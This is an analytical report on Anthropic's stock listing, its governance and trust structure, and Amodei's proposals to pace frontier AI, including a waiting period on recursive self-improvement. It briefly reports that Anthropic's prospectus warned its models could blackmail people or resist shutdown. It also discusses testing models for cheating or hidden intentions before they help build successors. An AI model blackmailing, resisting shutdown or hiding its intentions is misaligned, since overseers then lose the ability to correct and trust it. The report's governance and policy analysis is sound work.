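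The essay's proposals also make preemption riskier. If Congress set a speed limit that proved too high and barred the states from acting on the same danger, only a new federal law could tighten it. Anthropic can avoid this by treating the federal rule as a minimum that states may exceed, or by letting a federal agency strengthen it. Cimino's promised revisions move slightly towards the first option, but he still wants common federal standards for disclosure and incident reporting.

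These are changes in what Anthropic says it will support. No revised bill appears to have become public by early December, so the public cannot check whether the company has lowered the burden on Commerce, required licences for evaluators or restored the states' power to suspend a model. FRONTIER will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so its supporters may soon have to reintroduce it.

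## The stock market listing and who can hold Anthropic to account

No federal law is in force, so the people who could stop Anthropic from selling a dangerous model are mostly its own executives, directors and owners. Members of the public became part owners on 19 November, but Anthropic had structured its shares to give them almost no say in how the company is run.

### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It raised about $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

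The next day the price fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, as Zinner wrote in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). By 28 November, Nolan reported, Anthropic's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At a value of exactly $1 trillion, people who bought at the offering price would have lost about a third of their money in nine days.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered to lend it some of the money for that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Anthropic expects to receive about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

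### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Besides the warning about existential risk, it told investors that its models could blackmail people or resist being shut down, according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing still played down the danger. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

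He also said that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals without it. This is more revealing than the warnings, which the company had to include. Amodei had urged great caution about self-improvement only a month before Anthropic was asking investors to back a business that depended on it.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. That proved a little too pessimistic, because eleven days after the listing Amodei delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

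### What the legal form allows

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company can have little choice but to accept a very good takeover offer. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by rejecting such a high offer from Elon Musk, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company.

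According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore hold back a profitable model for the sake of safety.

They don't have to, though. The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Members of the public cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, but shareholders in a listed company can if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily have that much. But Delaware courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in it.

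Anthropic recognised this weakness early on. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't hold them accountable for it. Anthropic created the trust to help address this. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

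There were four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the final prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

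The trustees are distinguished people, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. If they had to judge whether a model was too dangerous, the trustees would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the founders control through a special share.

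| Class of share | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
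| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their share of the votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at the company. The trust is unusual, but founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

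### Who could halt a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic is making a great deal of money from a model and finds evidence that it might be dangerous.

If Amodei wants to withdraw it, hardly anyone could stop him. Public shareholders don't have enough votes. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, have no vote on such matters. The board could overrule him, but the founders choose three of its members, and a trust that exists to protect the company's mission chooses the rest.

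It is much harder to say what would happen if Amodei wanted to keep selling the model. The board could order him to stop or replace him, as boards normally can. The four directors chosen by the trust could do this on their own if all four seats were filled and they all agreed, but one seat was empty in early October. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). If the three trust directors had voted for a halt and the other three directors had voted against it, Amodei could therefore have blocked it. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter for the listing, so the rule may have changed, but an empty seat would still leave the trust's directors without a majority.

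If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them, but they would first have to find out about the danger, and replacing directors might take too long if customers were already using the model. As originally designed, the trust was entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Continuing to sell an existing model would probably not require notice. The trustees can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, which might be their best way to learn of a problem that executives had missed or played down.

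The trustees' decision might not be final either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that similarly argued a supermajority of investors could end it. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was not public in October.

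With the new share classes, this power seems to have moved. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, if the employees support them, to overrule the trust, which Anthropic described this year as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." That should make it harder for outside investors to get rid of the trust for costing them money. But it offers little protection if the founders want to carry on, which is when an independent check would matter most.

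### Whether the staff would object

The employees could therefore have the deciding votes in a dispute between the founders and the trustees, so their beliefs matter. At the Nasdaq ceremony, Daniela Amodei joked that many people had called Anthropic weird, and attributed its difference from other technology companies largely to its "safety-first" culture. Nolan's five sources told her that the company had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew.

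Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and the AI safety community was probably never large enough to staff a company that size. Many of the newer employees must have joined for the usual reasons people join a successful technology company, including the prospect of valuable shares.

Other evidence suggests that concern about safety is still widespread. The 533 employees who signed July's letter on slowing automated AI development equal about a tenth of the present staff, and others may have agreed without signing. The five people who talked to a reporter are too few to show how the rest would vote.

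Since the listing, employees can see how delaying a model affects the value of their shares, which may make them less keen on delays. But those who can sell their shares can also better afford to resign in protest.

### The fear of market pressure

In October, New York City comptroller Mark Levine asked Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about its governance, its safety and the pace of development, Law360 reported in *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees public pension funds, which are important investors in listed companies. Anthropic contacted him that week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but went ahead with the listing about five weeks later. The SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on corporate governance and workers' rights, also urged caution.

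Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when serving the public became costly. She wondered whether competition from Chinese models with few restrictions would lead companies like Anthropic to rethink their guardrails. Benefit to humanity can't be measured as precisely as profit, and Kreps doubted that executives could judge their own contribution well, because people in Silicon Valley tend to believe that their work is good for humanity.

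Anthropic's answer to concerns about accountability is mostly its corporate structure. The founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that whether people were obsessed with safety or paid it little attention would make "a gigantic difference" to how AI turns out.

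This is a good answer to the fear that shareholders will vote safety down or force a sale, but it does less to address the company's bills. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from 30 September. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

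Anthropic could still afford to be careful in the short run. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it had $131 billion on hand, and it has since raised another $117 billion. It could probably withdraw its best model for several months and still pay everyone it owes. So the listing may have made a short pause easier by giving Anthropic money it does not have to repay.

A long pause would be different, because Anthropic can meet commitments of that size only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Its suppliers' contracts also give them rights that their shares don't, including over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But if Anthropic ever relaxes its safeguards for money, I would expect its computing bills to be a bigger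 cause than its shareholders.

### The safety community's own interest in Anthropic

AI safety groups are among the outsiders best able to tell whether Anthropic is giving in to such pressure, but many of them have ties to the company. Anthropic hires from the community at salaries non-profits can't match, and it decides which evaluators get access to its systems. Some of the community's long-standing donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

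Much larger sums may follow. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into its Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr cites an estimate that the fund, staff pledges and matching gifts from the company could provide $156 billion for charity. That estimate apparently leaves out at least part of the founders' pledge, since the pledge and the fund alone total more than $180 billion.

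Most of this money could go to global health or other causes. But 1 percent of the fund would be about $700 million, an enormous amount for a field of mostly small non-profits.

The fund's Class N shares give it no general vote at Anthropic, but they do give it a strong interest in the share price. Each $10 change in the price adds or removes about $8.5 billion. Anthropic has told investors that its business needs recursive self-improvement. A group that depends on the fund's grants might want to ban it, but a ban could wipe out much of the money behind the group's own budget. Independent grant-makers could protect critics from retaliation, but this conflict would remain unless the fund sold its shares and invested in something else. Selling would also make sense for a community that lost one of its largest donors when FTX collapsed.

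Dan Hendrycks has claimed that these ties already keep people quiet. He said some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He named no groups, and none appears to have answered him in public. Hendrycks led the campaign, so he has a reason to take silence as agreement.

His claim is plausible, given how much evaluators need Anthropic's cooperation. But METR has twice published criticism of the company's risk reports, so dependence doesn't silence everyone. Such a group may find it easier to publish a careful technical objection than to sign a statement calling the company unsafe. Safety groups could make their silence easier to interpret by publishing what they receive from Anthropic, its founders and its staff.

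## The second pacing essay and whether its measures slow anything

Amodei published his second pacing essay eleven days after the listing. He announced several measures at once, and reporters often merged them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the training delay and the hold on releases as a single six-week pause.

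### What stops and what continues

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation of models | Smaller-scale research; use of current models | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already on the market | When Anthropic judges its misuse filters good enough | Anyone can see a release; few can judge the filters |
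| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Safety and security work with it; all research with older models | After 14 days for each model | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Staff move | Capabilities work by more than 100 further employees | Capabilities work by their colleagues | Open-ended | Mainly staff |

Anthropic delayed training because it decided that its next models needed better alignment and security than it had, and nobody can steal a model's weights before the model is trained. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is hard to judge that number without knowing how serious the issues were. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them, and that the company now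 keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the release pause presumably began after that. The company also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This smaller step is more directly relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a model can help build its successor only if the company uses it internally.

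The staff move may set Anthropic back the most in the long run. The company had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and the people now joining them include several of its most senior capabilities leaders. More than 100 people is only about 2 percent of the staff, but probably a much larger share of those who improve the models. The pretraining team will have to work without the leaders it lost, whereas a delayed training run can still use what the company learned during the delay.

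Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether anyone could rule out safetywashing, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computing power to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public deception.

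The evaluators are a better safeguard than a possible whistleblower. Johnson says METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access". A frontier training run uses a great many chips for weeks, so people with that access should notice one. But during METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power, and that kind of record would show whether the delay was real.

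### The five principles

Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on every company at or near the frontier. He proposed five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process.
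3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators like those Amodei proposed in September.
4. **A speed limit on RSI.** Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would control how fast the most capable models improve.

The first two principles would apply before release as well as after it.

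Amodei suggests two ways to apply the fifth. The government could cap the computing power companies use for AI research, or block models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He suggests that Congress empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when to impose a pause.

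Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers the cap. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also studies ways to slow AI down. He thinks regulators deciding whether a model is safe enough will have to make contested judgements, because people know so little about measuring the risk. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

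Amodei is right that a cap gives a company no particular reason to improve its safeguards. But his alternative depends on tests that models are learning to recognise, while a regulator enforcing a cap mostly has to count chips and check what they are used for. A cap would also keep working if the safety tests turned out to be wrong.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei thinks RSI is a matter of degree and that people are wrong to treat it as all-or-nothing. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other is what he calls full RSI, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do it."

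The wait is meant to keep companies away from that extreme. It would begin once a company had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Suppose a company has been using model A for its research and finishes training model B on 1 March. A 60-day wait would require its researchers to keep using A to improve future models until 30 April, and a 90-day wait until 30 May. Meanwhile they could test B. If they found that it cheated or hid its intentions, they could deal with the fault before B wrote any code for model C or graded any of C's training. Without a wait, B could start work on C the same day. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

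A wait would not forbid full RSI. If B could build C alone, it could legally begin on day 61, unless the government blocked it under another principle. The rule would give people time to look at each generation but would not require them to understand it.

Lawmakers would also have to define "significantly greater", or a company could improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Lawmakers would need to separate capabilities research from safety research, which is hard when the same work can make a model both more reliable and more useful. And if a company were allowed to sell B during the wait, it would have to stop customers from using B to build their own frontier models.

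Anthropic's trial lasts 14 days, which is 16 to 23 percent as long as the wait Amodei wants Congress to require. A Reuters report in The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to satisfy investors and keep up with its rivals. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait. But he also argues that a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to overtake it, which is a reason for Anthropic both to start with a short wait and to keep it short.

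Unless Anthropic has another strong model nearly ready, the trial's first 14-day wait could be months away, because the company will not start pretraining its next model before January. The wait will also add less than two weeks of delay if Anthropic already spends several days testing a new model before its researchers rely on it.

### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

Amodei calls the training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

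The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The model measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to reach each milestone.

One milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they used to estimate when this would happen from the length of the tasks that AI could complete, but were unhappy with that method because nobody knew what length would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers and extrapolate from how quickly the extra speed doubles. For example,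 if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. After two doublings it would be 2, and they would work three times as fast.

The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The forecasters had moved the date earlier because of METR's findings on Anthropic's speed.

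A six-week delay makes little difference in this model because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on a smaller scale, with help from the AI models they already have. A training run that begins in January will therefore use better methods than one that began in November.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the next model would make research 5 to 7 percent faster than the current one. If the company gets that model 42 days late, it loses 5 to 7 percent of 42 days' work, or two to three days.

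This estimate probably doesn't conflict with Amodei's claim that continued research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay," which appears in a footnote that *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes. Amodei is probably talking about when the next model arrives, and Lifland about when some later model becomes dangerous. The next model could be a month late and hardly affect when its successors arrive. For the same reason, the delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow AI down.

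In the model, the 14-day wait slows development more than the six-week delay because the company repeats the wait with every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a wait would postpone superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
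|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The later milestones are delayed more because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model, which then has its own wait. As progress speeds up, a model that is 60 days out of date also falls further behind the newest one. But Gould and Bostock explain that even a long wait doesn't slow the company much, because it can do research with its best older model, which is only slightly worse.

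These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave only even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. So the expected date has since moved by more than any of these measures would delay it. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because an error that makes the forecast dates too early affects the forecasts both with and without a wait.

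Some of the assumptions could change the estimate a lot. Lifland says he was generous in applying the 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model, which a company would probably resist. But he thinks the two to three days slightly underestimate the effect of the training delay. The figure also appears to leave out the loss of more than 100 people from capabilities work. If the model Anthropic is about to train were itself the dangerous one, getting it a month late would delay the danger by about a month.

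Slowing Anthropic also matters less if OpenAI gets there first. A law that applied to both companies would avoid that problem, but on these figures it would still gain only about four months. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not provide that much time.

The estimates only measure lost time, though, and Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment. If the work done in those six weeks stops a foreign government from stealing the next model's weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely changes when AI becomes dangerous.

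### How the safety community reacted

Lifland called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He supported the first three principles and thought the waiting period was promising but should be longer. He also thought Anthropic's trial would be useful practice for slowing down this way.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time researchers need. He thinks making the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes to, would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

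Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. He also accepted Amodei's reply to people who say that China makes any slowdown impossible, which was that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. From what he knew of them, he supported the three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei endorsed. He still considered Anthropic's safety practices inadequate.

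The mathematician Olle Häggström was much angrier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h. When he saw the 14-day wait, he revised that to 85 km/h.

Häggström assumed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before it lost control, and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait, for a total delay of 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that, at 37 days, mainly because they assumed research would continue with older models. Their lower figure, if anything, strengthens his complaint.

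He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. By late November this had become a wider argument about "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised his argument.

On LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley defended Amodei. He pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers and improving its security, and he argued that it could make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. That would be the case if things had an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic building the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance with somebody else building it.

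That follows if Anthropic is sure to win and its decision to stop influences nobody. But raising awareness is half of what SURA's supporters propose. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. On Dearnaley's figures, stopping would be the better choice only if it had more than about a 57 percent chance of causing that slowdown, which seems optimistic. If Anthropic had only an even chance of winning the race, the threshold would fall to about 29 percent. All these probabilities are guesses, but Anthropic's case for continuing is much weaker if it isn't confident of staying ahead.

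### Which complaints the essay answers

The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic is pursuing RSI. Amodei's position on full RSI is now fairly close to that of the protesters who want to ban it, if by RSI they mean AI that autonomously builds its successor. But they would also forbid the steps towards it, which he would only regulate and Anthropic is still taking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had asked the company to stop immediately, but it has offered only to wait two weeks between model generations.

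Anthropic has also postponed training its next generation of models because it decided its safeguards were not good enough for them, which is close to what its old Responsible Scaling Policy would have required. Some people were angry when the company dropped its pledge to pause, and it has not renewed that pledge. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise them over time.

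Amodei has gone further to answer the critics of the October draft bill. He now wants the government to license outside testers and to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. He also says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Outside control of internal use would also answer Nathan Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework. A law along these lines would meet most of the objections to the draft, but so far these are only principles in an essay.

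Anthropic has done much less to answer Calvin's complaints about computing power. It has not offered to buy fewer chips, and Amodei is less keen on the rule that would limit how companies use them. The five principles and the voluntary steps also don't address the founders' power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the safety community's financial dependence on the company. Mandatory incident reports and embedded evaluators would make it harder to mislead Congress about the next accident, the way Anthropic did in the summer.

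### The opposite charge

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Amodei from the other side. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) on the conservative site Townhall. Anthropic has since slowed down a little without asking for permission. Sacks then called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping its regulation for its own benefit, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarised an Axios column.

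In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules that "cement their market position and block new competitors."

The waiting period would be a poor way to protect Anthropic from competitors. It would most hurt the company with the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic, and small companies far from the frontier would not have to wait at all. The accusation fits the other principles better, because a newcomer that caught up would need evaluators, auditors and security good enough to satisfy a regulator, and Anthropic already has most of these. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but any serious safety law would be easier for a rich company to follow.

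### Motives

The rise in Anthropic's shares made some people suspicious. Nolan reported that the shares jumped roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November. In early trading they were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, which implies a previous close of about $91.50. That puts the company's value before the essay at around $1.65 trillion, far above the roughly $1 trillion that *Fortune* had given two days earlier.

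Investors may have thought that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to cause a disaster, or that a six-week delay would not hurt its sales. They may also have been reacting to other news. The shares had fallen about 8.5 percent on their second day of trading, so a move of this size was not unusual. Even if investors liked the essay, that doesn't show that Amodei wrote it to please them.

The timing proves little either. Anthropic announced the delay after its listing, too late to impress buyers beforehand, but it also had good reason to wait if it expected the news to put them off. Amodei says only that the company decided on the delay "recently". Zarkesh's letter of 26 November had already praised it, so Anthropic probably did not invent it for the announcement. Politics may have mattered as much as the share price. Voters had just punished the AI industry in the midterm elections,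 and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to change hands.

Amodei insists that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, nor any "credible concern that such an incident had occurred". No evidence contradicts this. But Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Discovering that a model can do something dangerous is not an incident, so Amodei's denial would be accurate even if such a discovery had made the company more anxious to protect its weights.
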